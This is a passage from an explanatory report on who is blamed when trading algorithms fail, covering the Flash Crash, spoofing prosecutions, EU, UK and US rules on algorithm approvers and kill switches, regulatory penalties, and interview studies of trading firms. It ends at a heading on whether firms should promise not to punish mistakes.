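Blame shifted several times. Early reports suggested a typing mistake, and many people then blamed high-frequency traders. Attention moved to one fund company's algorithm after the joint report, and to Sarao after his arrest. In *High-Frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance and the Flash Crash* (2016), the sociologist Christian Borch examined how and why the crash became so important in debates about automated trading. He found that people use it to illustrate how such trading works, and more often to warn of algorithms running amok.

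The warning fits the evidence poorly. Waddell & Reed's algorithm followed its settings, the high-frequency traders carried on much as usual, and the damage came from the combination. But a combination of ordinary behaviour is harder to tell as a story than one man trading from his parents' house. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still devotes its short account of the crash to the argument that Sarao triggered it, and adds that he made $900,000 that day.

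### The programmer

Jitesh Thakkar was a software developer in Illinois whose company had developed customised software that Sarao used for spoofing. In February 2018 US prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019), it was their first spoofing case against someone who was not a trader.

The main question at the trial in April 2019 was whether Thakkar knew what the software was for. Writing a program that places and cancels orders quickly is not in itself deceptive, since many honest traders place and cancel orders all day. Partway through the trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, finding no evidence of any agreement with Sarao. The jury could not agree on the remaining counts, though ten of the twelve jurors favoured acquittal, and prosecutors chose not to retry him (Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary"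 Spoofing Case* (2019)). A judge permanently dismissed the case on 23 April.

The CFTC dropped its civil charges against Thakkar in 2020, while his company accepted an injunction and agreed to pay $72,600. This did not give programmers general immunity. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law advised people who provide technical services to traders to prepare a defence in case a client misbehaves. A message showing that Thakkar understood the scheme might well have changed the outcome, even if the code had been the same.

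### Can the law deal with interacting algorithms?

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the law professor Yesha Yadav starts from the Sarao case and argues more broadly that the three usual standards of legal liability work badly when algorithms do most of the trading. The standards are intent, negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), and strict liability, which requires neither, so even a careful defendant can be liable.

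Yadav's first reason is that people must program trading algorithms in advance, based on a best guess about how the market and other algorithms will behave. Some error is inevitable, and a firm that simplifies its algorithm to avoid error may no longer make money. The second reason is contagion. Algorithms in different markets react to one another within moments, so a small error can cause far more harm than the firm responsible could pay for.

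Waddell & Reed's sale shows the difficulty with each standard. The firm intended to hedge rather than to disrupt the market. To prove negligence, a claimant would have to show that the firm's settings were unreasonable, which would be difficult because a 9% rate was common, although the order's size and lack of a price limit would help the claim. Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to show that the settings were unreasonable, but would still have to prove that this sale caused the crash. Damages could also ruin a single fund company, even if they covered only investors who had sold near the bottom.

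The best reply to Yadav is that regulators rarely need to prove who caused a crash, because they can punish conduct that is wrong whatever the market does next. Sarao's conviction depended on his intent to cancel orders. In December 2018, the trader Jiongsheng Zhao also pleaded guilty to spoofing the E-mini market (U.S. Department of Justice). Sarao then helped the government improve the software it uses to detect manipulation, and prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. In its case against Knight, a careless firm, the SEC had to prove only that the firm's controls were inadequate. It did not need to show intent or trace every price move to Knight's orders.

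This reply is convincing for manipulation and for missing controls. It does not answer Yadav on the crash itself, where a lawful sale through a working algorithm may have done most of the harm. For such cases, Yadav favours structural remedies, including better supervision and ways to contain contagion. The five-second pause in E-mini trading was a crude form of containment that took effect without anyone having to identify a culprit. The pause may not fully explain the recovery, though, because Aldrich and colleagues found that the normal link between futures and share trading did not return until about 2:55, nearly ten minutes later.

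## Trading rules that make named people answerable for algorithms

Trading rules assign duties in advance, so after a failure a regulator only has to check whether the people responsible carried them out. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States make different people answerable for an algorithm, and their power over it varies widely.

### The EU: duties for the firm, roles for its staff

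The European Commission's rules for algorithmic trading place almost every duty on the firm, but the firm must appoint people to certain roles. Senior management must designate a person to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. That person or another designated one must review any material change to the live system. The firm must record what changed and when, who changed it and who approved it. At Knight, such a record would probably have identified the people who chose to reuse the old flag, whom the SEC's order leaves out.

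The firm must also set clear lines of accountability and separate its trading desks from risk and compliance staff so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. It needs enough people who understand its algorithms and its legal duties. Risk and compliance staff need the skill to follow up automatic alerts and the authority to challenge a desk. Compliance staff need only "a general understanding" of how the algorithms work, but they must always be in contact with whoever can use the kill function.

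The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it and start remedial action where necessary, but may not have the power to stop it. The firm must have a kill function, and it decides which staff can use it. The firm must also test its contact procedures so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, which suggests that the person monitoring the algorithm is not always the person who can stop it. A firm could apparently comply with these rules even if its trader had to phone someone else to get the kill function used. If the call took four minutes, it would be unfair to hold the trader responsible for the orders the algorithm sent during that time.

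One provision does protect traders by requiring firms to have procedures to ensure that the trader in charge hears about any change to how the systems work. This is meant to prevent lapses like the one in November 2020, when nobody told Citigroup's Delta One desk about a software update.

The penalties for breaching the regulation come from MiFID II, the directive it supplements. MiFID II requires member states to be able to punish managers and anyone else whom national law holds responsible for a firm's breach, so whether an ordinary trader counts as responsible depends on the country. The available penalties include temporary bans from management and, for individuals, fines with a maximum of at least €5 million.

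### ESMA's guidance after the Citigroup crash

After Citigroup set off a crash in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls and found that practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA (2026) published the resulting guidance in February. It is not binding, but it describes what national supervisors should look for.

Somebody independent of the trader must also monitor the algorithm. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it says an IT department does not have the powers or tools to challenge a trader. A firm therefore cannot comply simply by giving the job to either one.

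ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits for hard blocks together. A trader should not be able to lift a block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit first. The trader also should not be able to get around a block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

Soft blocks remain optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. It suggests that traders should have to do something active to override one, such as retyping the order's details, and that repeated soft warnings should alert the monitoring staff. Both measures would probably have helped at Citigroup, where one click dismissed 646 soft warnings and nobody else saw them. Firms should also count how often their controls are triggered, so they can tell whether their traders face an occasional useful warning or hundreds of meaningless ones.

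The guidance also allows a firm to let traders set their own soft limits, provided it trains them to do so. A trader who chose the limit has more control than one who was given it, so it is fairer to hold that trader responsible when the warning comes too late.

ESMA wants limits on the size of both parent and child orders, with a running total to stop an algorithm from sending more than the parent order called for. The running total is a good safeguard against a fault like Knight's. It would not by itself have stopped Citigroup's basket, because each stock in the basket was a separate parent order and most of those were within the firm's limits.

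A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains legally responsible for it. ESMA adds that the firm must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. The supplier may still have obligations to the firm under their contract.

### The UK: a senior manager and "reasonable steps"

The UK kept its own version of the EU regulation after Brexit, and the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* still contains the rules on designated approvers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes named individuals personally accountable for defined areas of a firm's business.

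HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that the regime began in 2016, when confidence in the oversight of finance was low after the financial crisis. Senior managers are the top tier, and a regulator must approve them before they take up their posts. Certified staff, the tier below, are those whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers, and the firm itself must assess them every year. Conduct rules apply to both groups and to most other employees in finance.

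A senior manager does not automatically answer for everything that goes wrong. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can take action over a firm's breach if it shows that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

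The burden of proof is on the regulator. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament changed it in 2016.

Suppose auditors at two firms report that nobody checks whether traders are right to override warnings. At one firm, the senior manager pays for a fix, sets a deadline and checks that the work is finished. At the other, the senior manager passes the report to a committee and hears no more about it. If a mistaken order later gets through both firms' controls, the loss could be the same, but the first manager has a good defence and the second probably does not. The defence depends on what each manager knew and could do at the time, including whether they delegated the work sensibly and supervised it.

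This standard does fairly well on Porter and colleagues' test of whether a duty is practically achievable. A senior manager usually can't stop a bad order within seconds, but can spend money on controls for years beforehand. It is harder to decide how much the manager should have known about technical details handled several levels below. Knight's chief executive, who was subject to different rules, sincerely certified controls that would not have stopped a fault in the router.

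### Owners for the algorithm and the kill switch

In supervisory statement SS5/18, the PRA (2018) describes the chain of responsibility for banks and large investment firms in more detail. A firm's management body should identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and record this in the manager's statement of responsibilities. Each algorithm should also have one or more owners, who are accountable for its use and performance. Owners must ensure that the firm has developed and tested the algorithm properly and uses it as intended.

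The PRA also expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches to stop trading, to assign ownership of them and to test how quickly they work. A person must be involved in restarting trading, and the written procedure should identify who has the authority to do it. Risk staff should be able to challenge algorithmic trading and ultimately restrict it.

Every risk control needs an owner too. The firm should keep a list of each control's current setting, who can change it and which other controls it depends on. Citigroup left its threshold for price moves unreviewed for two years. With such a list, someone could have identified the threshold's owner and asked why it was still at 15%.

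SS5/18 also calls for algorithms to be tested by people who did not write the code. Traders must understand an algorithm's characteristics before they trade with it. This helps them supervise it, but also makes ignorance a weaker excuse if it fails.

These expectations tie responsibility to power more closely than the EU regulation does, though some gaps remain. An algorithm's owner could be accountable for its performance while a second person owns its limits and a third owns the kill switch. This separation is a sensible safeguard, because an owner who profits from an algorithm should not be free to loosen its limits. But before blaming the owner for a failure, a firm should check whether the owner could have changed the control that failed.

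### Certifying the people who approve algorithms

Under the FCA's rules, a firm must certify anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, a change to one, or a combination of several. It must also certify anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, or who has significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of that compliance. These requirements apply whether the firm wrote the algorithm or bought it.

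Firms often collect several signatures before they deploy an algorithm, so the FCA specifies whose approval counts. If a risk manager approves the limits and a technologist approves the code, both count as approvers of the algorithm. If a junior and a senior technologist both sign off the code, normally only the senior one counts as an approver, but both do if the firm's procedures do not require the senior person to review the junior's decision in detail.

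The last of these rules holds the person who did the real checking accountable, because a senior signature may be a formality. The senior person is still accountable, even if they looked less closely.

A trader who only watches an algorithm does not necessarily fall under this certification rule, which covers people who manage the monitoring. The trader may still need a certificate for another reason, such as trading the firm's own money in a way that could cause significant harm. A separate rule for staff who deal with clients excludes anyone whose work does not require significant discretion, judgement or technical skill. The FCA says this is likely to exclude roles that are "simple or largely automated".

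Someone who makes no real choices can therefore fall outside the client-dealing rule, which is roughly how it should be. That person must still follow the conduct rules, one of which requires due skill, care and diligence, and the FCA can fine or ban individuals who break them. A British trader who clicked through warnings could therefore in principle face a personal penalty even without holding a certificate. The FCA would have to show that the trader had been careless by a reasonable standard, and the trader would have a stronger defence if the warning was an unreadable pop-up.

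Certification also gives the employer considerable power. If a firm refuses to renew an employee's certificate, the employee can no longer do that job there, and no regulator has to prove misconduct.

### What the FCA found inside ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some idea of whether firms know who is responsible for what. It covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest assessment of its own compliance, asked for more data and met some of the firms.

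All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Most kept complete lists of their algorithms, and many of these lists showed who owned each algorithm and who was approved to operate it. At some firms, a senior manager had to approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

In other cases, the list did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm. Some firms had not properly defined or documented who owned their pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some were unclear about who owned important parts of the deployment process. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms did not have a good understanding of how they had been developed.

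Poor records of this kind are bad for the supervising trader, because when nobody wrote down who owned a limit, an investigator can establish who launched the order much more easily than who should have changed the limit. The review does not show that this has happened. The FCA gives no figures for most of its findings, so "some firms" could mean two or six. The review also covered only ten firms, and banks such as Citigroup were not among them.

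The FCA followed up with individual feedback and, where it thought them appropriate, attestations, in which a senior person formally states that the firm has done or will do something. It used attestations with two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. An attestation puts a senior person's name to a specific repair before anything has gone wrong, so it is more useful than a general assurance that the controls comply.

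### The planned end of certification

In April 2026 the British government decided to remove certification from the Act, leaving the regulators to write a lighter replacement. Most of the 58 organisations and individuals who responded to its consultation had criticised the yearly reassessments as a burden, and several called the certificate a formality. A small minority argued that certification strengthens the sense of personal accountability among staff below the senior managers.

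On 22 October the FCA and PRA opened consultations on ending certification for about 139,000 people, who perform about 261,000 certified functions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA estimates that its proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year. Under the proposals, firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for their approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that this could let unsuitable people in.

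*The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) reports that the necessary legislation was still a bill in early November. For now, firms must still certify the people who approve algorithms.

Even if certification ends, the government intends to keep senior managers accountable and the regulators will keep their power to make conduct rules, so the person who approved an algorithm could still be held responsible. But linking that person to the algorithm would depend more on the firm's own records, which the FCA has just found incomplete at some firms. It would be sensible to require every firm to name its approvers and control owners, even if they no longer need certificates.

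### The US: supervising people and identifying operators

American securities law mostly holds supervisors responsible for other people. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can act against a person at a broker who failed reasonably to supervise someone who then broke securities law. An algorithm is not a person, so a trader who watches one carelessly has not failed to supervise in this sense. To act against a supervisor, the SEC would have to find an employee under them who broke the law, and an honest typing mistake may not count as a violation.

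A supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and the supervisor followed them and had no reason to think others were ignoring them. Otherwise the SEC can fine the supervisor, suspend them for up to a year or bar them from the industry. It can also charge an individual with causing a firm's violation, including a violation of the Market Access Rule.

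The standard for futures is broader. The CFTC requires registered firms, and registered individuals with supervisory duties, to supervise their business diligently, and it can punish them for failing to do so even if no employee broke another rule. In 2015 the CFTC proposed special registration for some algorithmic traders, but in 2020 it withdrew the plan and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

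Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has required certain developers of algorithms for trading shares and similar securities to pass an exam and register as securities traders. The rule applies to people at a broker who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm, and to those who supervise that work day to day.

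If a head trader specifies a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that builds it, both must register, but a junior programmer on the team need not. This is a reasonable attempt to find the people with real control, and FINRA can clearly fine, suspend or bar those who register. The rule would not have covered Thakkar, because he was an outside developer and his software traded futures. It also might not cover a technician who installs finished code, as at Knight.

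CME Group requires each order to identify its operator. Under its Rule 576, each person who enters orders has a unique identifier, and nobody may trade under someone else's. For an automated system, the operator is whoever runs or monitors it. The exchange can then quickly find someone who knows what the system is doing. By contrast, Nasdaq in 2022 called a person who no longer ran Citigroup's trading.

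An investigator or employer may blame the operator identified on an order simply because that is the first name available, even though the identifier does not establish fault.

According to WatersTechnology's *Traders*, FINRA and the SEC also considered fining firms for "runaway" algorithms after the Flash Crash, while people at an industry conference were more worried about manipulation by human traders.

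### Duties and powers compared

| Role | Duty | Power to stop or change the algorithm | Possible personal sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader in charge (EU and UK) | Monitor live trading and respond in time | Depends on what the firm allows | Fine or ban, depending on national law; in the UK, for breaking conduct rules |
| Independent risk staff (EU and UK) | Monitor separately and challenge the trader | Authority to challenge; large UK firms should also let them restrict trading | As above |
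| Approver of an algorithm (EU and UK) | Authorise deployment and substantial updates | Can refuse or demand changes before launch | As above; in the UK, also loss of certificate |
| Algorithm owner (UK banks and large investment firms) | Ensure proper development, testing and use | Usually some, but others may own the limits and kill switch | Fine or ban for breaking conduct rules |
| Senior manager (UK) | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Can order and fund new controls; little power during a fast failure | Fine, restrictions or ban |
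| Supervisor at a securities broker (US) | Reasonably supervise staff | Depends on the job | Fine, suspension or bar |
| Registered developer (US) | Qualify, register and follow FINRA's rules | Can change the design; may have no role in live trading | Fine, suspension or bar |
| Operator of an automated system (CME) | Trade under their own identifier and follow exchange rules | Runs or monitors the system, within the firm's limits | Fine or loss of trading access |

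The rules guarantee the trader less power than anyone else in the table. Senior managers and approvers have more, but they must use most of it before the algorithm starts trading. A fair penalty must therefore depend on when a person could have acted as well as whether they had formal authority.

### How often regulators punish individuals

No public count seems to exist of individuals punished for failures of algorithmic controls, but the well-known cases suggest that such punishment is rare. All eight penalties that authorities imposed over the mistakes at Morgan Stanley, Knight and Citigroup fell on firms. The Chinese regulator punished four Everbright executives for trading after the firm's error and a fifth for misleading the public, rather than for the control failure itself.

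These are a few famous failures, and regulators may treat smaller ones differently. Exchanges discipline many people for minor breaches, and CME has fined and suspended individual traders for using other people's identifiers. But that offence is easy to prove and entirely within the trader's control, so these cases are weak evidence of who gets blamed for a faulty system.

The clearest American case against individuals involved Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker that gave its customers direct access to stock exchanges. In June 2014 the SEC charged the firm with violating the Market Access Rule and also charged two of its officials, Jeffrey Bell and Christina Fillhart. Thousands of traders, many of them overseas, had sent orders through Wedbush's systems, and the firm had let some customers control the risk settings meant to limit their own trading.

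Wedbush settled that November, admitted wrongdoing and paid a $2.44 million penalty. Bell and Fillhart settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings that they had caused the firm's violations, and paid a little over $85,000 between them. Both were senior people in the market access business, and the problem lasted well over a year. Unlike someone watching a screen when something suddenly goes wrong, they had the time and the standing to change how the business worked, so it was reasonable to hold them personally responsible. The size of the payments suggests that the SEC still considered the firm mainly at fault.

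The best British example comes from retail banking. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by Sabis, a technology company in the same group. The platform failed, many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly:

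£116,600 less 30% for settling = £81,620

Abarca relied on Sabis's assurance that it and its suppliers were ready, without adequately checking the basis for it. The case illustrates "reasonable steps" well. Abarca was the senior manager responsible for the outsourcing, and he could have asked harder questions before the move. The PRA did not need to show that he had caused the faults or could have repaired them on the day.

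Abarca looks a little like a crumple zone in one respect, because he was the only individual the regulators fined over a project that also involved the bank's board, other executives and Sabis. But he had a defined responsibility and real power to carry it out, the bank paid almost 600 times as much as he did, and TSB's systems lost their good reputation too.

Neither case involved a supervising trader or concerned a trading algorithm that went wrong. They show that regulators can punish managers for weak controls when they want to, but give no sign that regulators routinely pass the blame for system failures down to traders. The firm is probably easier to pursue, since the rules place most duties on it and it can afford a large fine, while a case against an individual needs evidence about what that person knew and could do.

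Much less is known about discipline inside firms, where a supervising trader is more likely to be punished. In the UK, firms have had to tell the regulators when they discipline staff for breaking conduct rules, but the public can't look up how a particular case ended. The government now plans to repeal the statutory duty to report such breaches and let the regulators decide what firms must tell them.

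American brokerage firms have to tell FINRA why a registered employee left, and some of this information is public. An unregistered technician's departure may leave no public record. A firm might also settle with a departing trader on confidential terms, or keep the trader and quietly fix the screen. Outsiders can't tell which is more common, so the shortage of official penalties against traders is poor evidence that traders go unpunished.

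## How trading firms handle errors: evidence from interviews and fieldwork

Most discipline inside trading firms is hidden from the public, but researchers who interview traders or sit in trading rooms see a little of it. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, give the most detailed account of how one firm handles failures. Between September 2017 and December 2020, they and their colleagues did 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly specialist algorithmic trading firms.

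Min and Borch also closely studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades futures at high speed with its own money. Since 2014 the firm has relied on a machine-learning system that derives its own trading strategies from data. Min and Borch interviewed 18 of the firm's people, some more than once, visited three times for a couple of days each, and read 324 pages of confidential documents, including incident reports.

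Tyler let the researchers name it, which is unusual in such a secretive industry. Its managers saw the firm as a leader in risk management and hoped to set a standard for others, so they had a reason to make it look good. Min and Borch checked what people told them against documents and colleagues' accounts, and were convinced that the firm's commitment was genuine. But they also think Tyler has probably gone further than most of its competitors, so the case is much stronger evidence of what a trading firm can do than of what trading firms usually do.

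### Two theories of accidents

Min and Borch draw on two theories that disagree about whether organisations can prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first, normal accident theory, from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that two features make a system prone to accidents. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators cannot immediately see or understand. The other is tight coupling, where the output of one part feeds straight into the next, with little slack or time to step in. He argued that a system with both will eventually have a serious accident whatever its operators do, and often without any human error. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity.

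Min and Borch say automated markets have both features. American shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and the fastest algorithms react to each other's orders within millionths of a second. Some of what happened in the 2010 Flash Crash fits Perrow's point about safety devices. For several stocks, the New York Stock Exchange's public data fell more than 20 seconds behind on average, while the faster data it sold directly to trading firms was hardly delayed. Many firms' systems compared the two feeds and stopped trading when the two differed. This was sensible for each firm, but it took buyers out of a falling market. The official investigators did not consider these pauses a dominant cause of the crash, though some researchers give them more weight.

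The second theory comes from research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and fire services, which do dangerous work with few accidents. These researchers conclude that good organisation can prevent most failures. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five habits that such organisations share:

- staff look for small failures and report them
- they distrust simple explanations of what went wrong
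- they pay close attention to how operations are actually running
- they prepare to recover from surprises
- in an incident, the person with the most relevant expertise takes the decisions, whatever their rank.

Most of the organisations in this research are public bodies with little competition, so they were under no pressure to give up some safety for more profit, whereas trading firms face that pressure every day.

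Min and Borch use the two theories to interpret markets and firms rather than to test which is right. A test would need accident rates from many firms, some with these habits and some without.

### What the theories imply about blame

Neither theory is mainly about blame, but each has consequences for it. Suppose a trading system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of failing in a way that no supervisor could foresee or stop. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the chance of at least one such failure is:

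1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If five traders take turns watching the system, each is equally likely to be on duty when it fails. Dismissing the one who was there is unfair, and it is useless because the replacement faces the same odds. If anyone is responsible, it is the people who decided to run the system and could have chosen a safer one. Perrow applied this reasoning to nuclear power, and thought there was a clear case for closing every nuclear plant in the United States.

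Some people can still be blamed under normal accident theory, though. Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident because he thought wrongdoing by financiers had caused it. Even if some accident is bound to happen eventually, a particular one may still be preventable. A hard block would have stopped Citigroup's $444 billion basket, and the firm's New York desk already had one.

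High-reliability research allows more blame but places most of it on managers, because it attributes accidents to poor management. Employees can still be at fault for hiding a mistake or ignoring an agreed procedure. But the first habit on the list depends on staff reporting small failures, including their own, and people who expect punishment have good reason not to report them.

### The severed cables

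In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that linked Tyler's London office to its trading system in the United States. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not break both. The system was next to the exchange's computers in Illinois and kept trading, but the staff in London could no longer monitor its orders closely.

They learned from an automatic alert that they had lost the connection. The head of trading then led the firm's planned response, working with Tyler's engineers, the network company and the exchange. He switched on a slower monitoring tool that the exchange provided, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill switch. All of this happened within 30 minutes of the firm learning of the problem.

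The head of trading was in a much better position than many of the people in the earlier cases. He knew what had failed, had the authority to stop everything and, unlike Knight's staff, had a procedure to follow. Min and Borch found that trading firms routinely use the kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler had lost no money when it used the switch, but it could no longer see its own orders clearly.

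Half an hour is still slow for an automated market. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a similar fault would have cost Tyler over $300 million in that time, assuming it had that much capital. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a fault in the trading itself. Even so, a firm that relies on a person to stop a runaway algorithm should not blame that person for the first few minutes of losses.

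The connection came back about 12 hours later. Staff then checked the system and all of its orders, and kept a backup network running for another 12 hours. They also held a post-mortem to look for the root cause and assess how well they had responded.

This is the closest thing in the study to a no-blame review, but it is a poor test of one because an anchor caused the outage and nobody at Tyler had made a mistake. Min and Borch do not describe a firm punishing or protecting an employee who made an error. The outage happened several months before their interviews began, so they had to reconstruct it from documents and people's memories.

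### Rehearsing a disaster

In the autumn of 2018, Tyler paid a leading American law firm to help it simulate a catastrophe. In the scenario, several of the system's strategies interacted badly, built up huge positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was broken. Staff had to loosen some of Tyler's controls to make this possible. They then went through a mock legal case, with the sort of questions a regulator would ask.

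The lawyers concluded that the system's protections were "extremely strong". They were not independent, since Tyler was their client, but the exercise did lead the firm to tighten some of its monitoring procedures. It probably also benefited individual employees. If a rehearsal reveals that nobody can say who set a limit, the firm can fix its records before it has to explain a real loss.

### Traders, developers and compliance staff

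Departments also argue with each other about who is at fault. Deicke (2013), in *Technology and Materiality in Financial Markets*, quotes a trader's complaint to an IT department, recorded in an earlier study by Marc Lenglet. The trader was using an algorithm that followed a percentage of the market's volume, the same general type that Waddell & Reed used in 2010. A client had set an end time of 5:35:00, expecting to take part in the closing auction, but the auction took place 16 seconds later, after the algorithm had stopped. The trader was left with a position of 3.5 million and reminded the developers of an earlier request to keep the algorithm running until the auction.

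Here a researcher observed a trader openly blaming developers, rather than inferring the blame. The case also shows how hard it can be to settle who is at fault. The algorithm did what its settings required, the client chose a time that was 16 seconds too early, and the developers had apparently not acted on a request. Deicke does not report who was held responsible for the position.

Lenglet also thought that compliance officers and exchanges find algorithms hard to assess and would rather deal with people, who are easier to find and question. If so, they have a reason to start with the trader even when the fault is in the code. Deicke disagrees, because electronic trading leaves detailed records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. Both could be right, since investigators can use good records to establish which order went out and who launched it, but are less likely to learn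 from them why a developer wrote the code as they did.

A 2013 German law required firms to label each order with the algorithm that produced it, to make algorithms easier to trace. Nathan Coombs, whose research Min and Borch summarise, found that the law gave compliance officers more power and involved them more closely in their firms' operations. This finding rests partly on interviews with regulators, who may have judged their own work too favourably. But the label is still useful because it lets an investigator examine the algorithm behind an order as well as the trader.

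The same trading can also look like an accident to one person and a crime to another. Robert Seyfert studied how high-frequency traders, their critics and regulators interpret unusual trading patterns, which they may regard as bugs, predatory trading or manipulation. If an algorithm sends and cancels 5,000 orders in a second, investigators who think it is a bug will ask who wrote and tested the code, while those who suspect manipulation will ask what the trader intended. Their first guess can therefore determine whom they question, before anyone has worked out who could have stopped the orders.

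Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016), in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, write that the people who run these systems often "lose grip on their tools". They ask how people can accept responsibility for what an algorithm does in a place they cannot reach. They raise this as a question for other researchers, so it is not evidence that firms blame the people who run these systems.

*The Stack Inversion* (Hansen, 2025) draws on 182 interviews with software developers, data scientists and others in the industry. Hansen argues that researchers pay too much attention to the algorithm and too little to the layers of computing it depends on. His argument is about how trading systems work, but it also bears on blame. At Citigroup, a failed data feed several layers down helped make the trader's mistake look like pure carelessness.

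Developers don't always understand these systems well either. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes a book by Borch about machine-learning systems that are becoming opaque even to their designers. The book is based on more than 200 interviews and over a decade of fieldwork. Shifting blame from the trader to the developer could therefore just make the developer the new crumple zone.

### Who gets the bonus?

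Deicke's master's thesis is one of the few sources on how firms divide pay when an algorithm does the trading, though its seven interviews can't establish what is normal in the industry. An interviewee at a firm that trades with its own money described a common arrangement in which some people have the ideas, others turn them into software, and "pilots" set the parameters and watch that the system does nothing stupid. The interviewee said it was difficult to divide the bonus fairly among them.

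These firms may find it much easier to pick someone to blame for a loss than someone to reward for a profit, even if their choice is no fairer. Profits usually build up over thousands of trades, so there is no single moment when somebody earned them, while a large loss often has a date, a time and a person on duty.

The interviewee's own firm mostly hired traders who could write code. This gives the supervising trader more control and makes it more reasonable to hold them responsible for a faulty program. But people are bad at spotting their own mistakes, which is why the PRA wants someone other than the author to test an algorithm.

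Another of Deicke's interviewees, who worked for an exchange, said, "The trader is responsible!" The "trader" here may be a company, so the remark is probably not strong evidence that the industry blames individuals. Exchanges deal with trading members, which are normally firms, and Deicke explains that they only need to know which organisation or legal person sent an order. An interviewee from a different exchange said that it could see who had sent the order but not what was behind it.

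One interviewee's remark about the Flash Crash is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone. The interviewee insisted that the technology was not defective and that the crash was a human failure, because a broker had used an algorithm so simple that "my son would not even use" it. In saying so, the interviewee blamed the user and protected the reputation of automated trading. The blame is also unfair, since the algorithm's 9% rate was not unusual. Deicke warns that most of the interviewees knew of the public criticism and wanted to defend their industry, so the remark is good evidence of how an insider might deflect blame but poor evidence about the crash.

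### "I don't want this to be shifted to me"

Watching people at work can help researchers check what traders say in interviews. For *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?* (2021), Souleles spent four weeks in 2019 with seven options traders at an American firm he calls TradeCo. He sat with them for nine or ten hours a day and tried to type everything they said.

Souleles argues that the traders who still supervise algorithms have "less and less control" over them, especially once the algorithms start reacting to each other. If he is right, it will become more unfair over time for firms to hold these traders responsible. But he makes this claim as part of a broader argument about automation and alienation, and he did not measure how much control traders had.

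Souleles heard the team argue about responsibility. They were considering a large bet that Tesla's share price would fall, and one trader reckoned it could lose them $600,000 by the end of the year if the price rose to $400. Several of them said they didn't care and would do whatever their leader wanted, since he felt most strongly about it. The leader, whom Souleles calls Jeff Miller, objected, "I don't want this to be shifted to me." He said that even if he had once had full accountability for the position, they should now take a vote.

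Miller was trying to share the blame for a possible loss with his colleagues months in advance. Because they were indifferent, he alone would have been responsible for a loss, although they would presumably have shared in any profit. They eventually settled on a smaller bet around the date of a Tesla debt payment. The share price fell soon after that date, so they probably made money and had no loss to blame on anyone.

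This is the clearest observation of people negotiating blame in these studies, but it concerns a human judgement about a company, so it does not show what the team would have done if an algorithm had malfunctioned. A trader watching an algorithm also has less chance to protect themselves in this way, because there is no vote before a bug appears.

Souleles and Hansen both worked with Min and Borch on the same research project, which Souleles says included 184 interviews. The studies' figures of 182, 184 and 189 interviews probably describe largely the same conversations at different stages of the project, so they shouldn't be added together or treated as independent confirmations.

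There is even less evidence about dismissals. Deicke's chapter on accountability discusses bonuses but not sackings. Souleles mentions that the TradeCo team had outlasted many other groups at the firm, but doesn't explain why the others had gone. Evidence is scarce partly because researchers mostly interview people who still have jobs in the industry, so they are unlikely to speak to traders who were blamed and dismissed.

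### Should firms promise not to punish mistakes?

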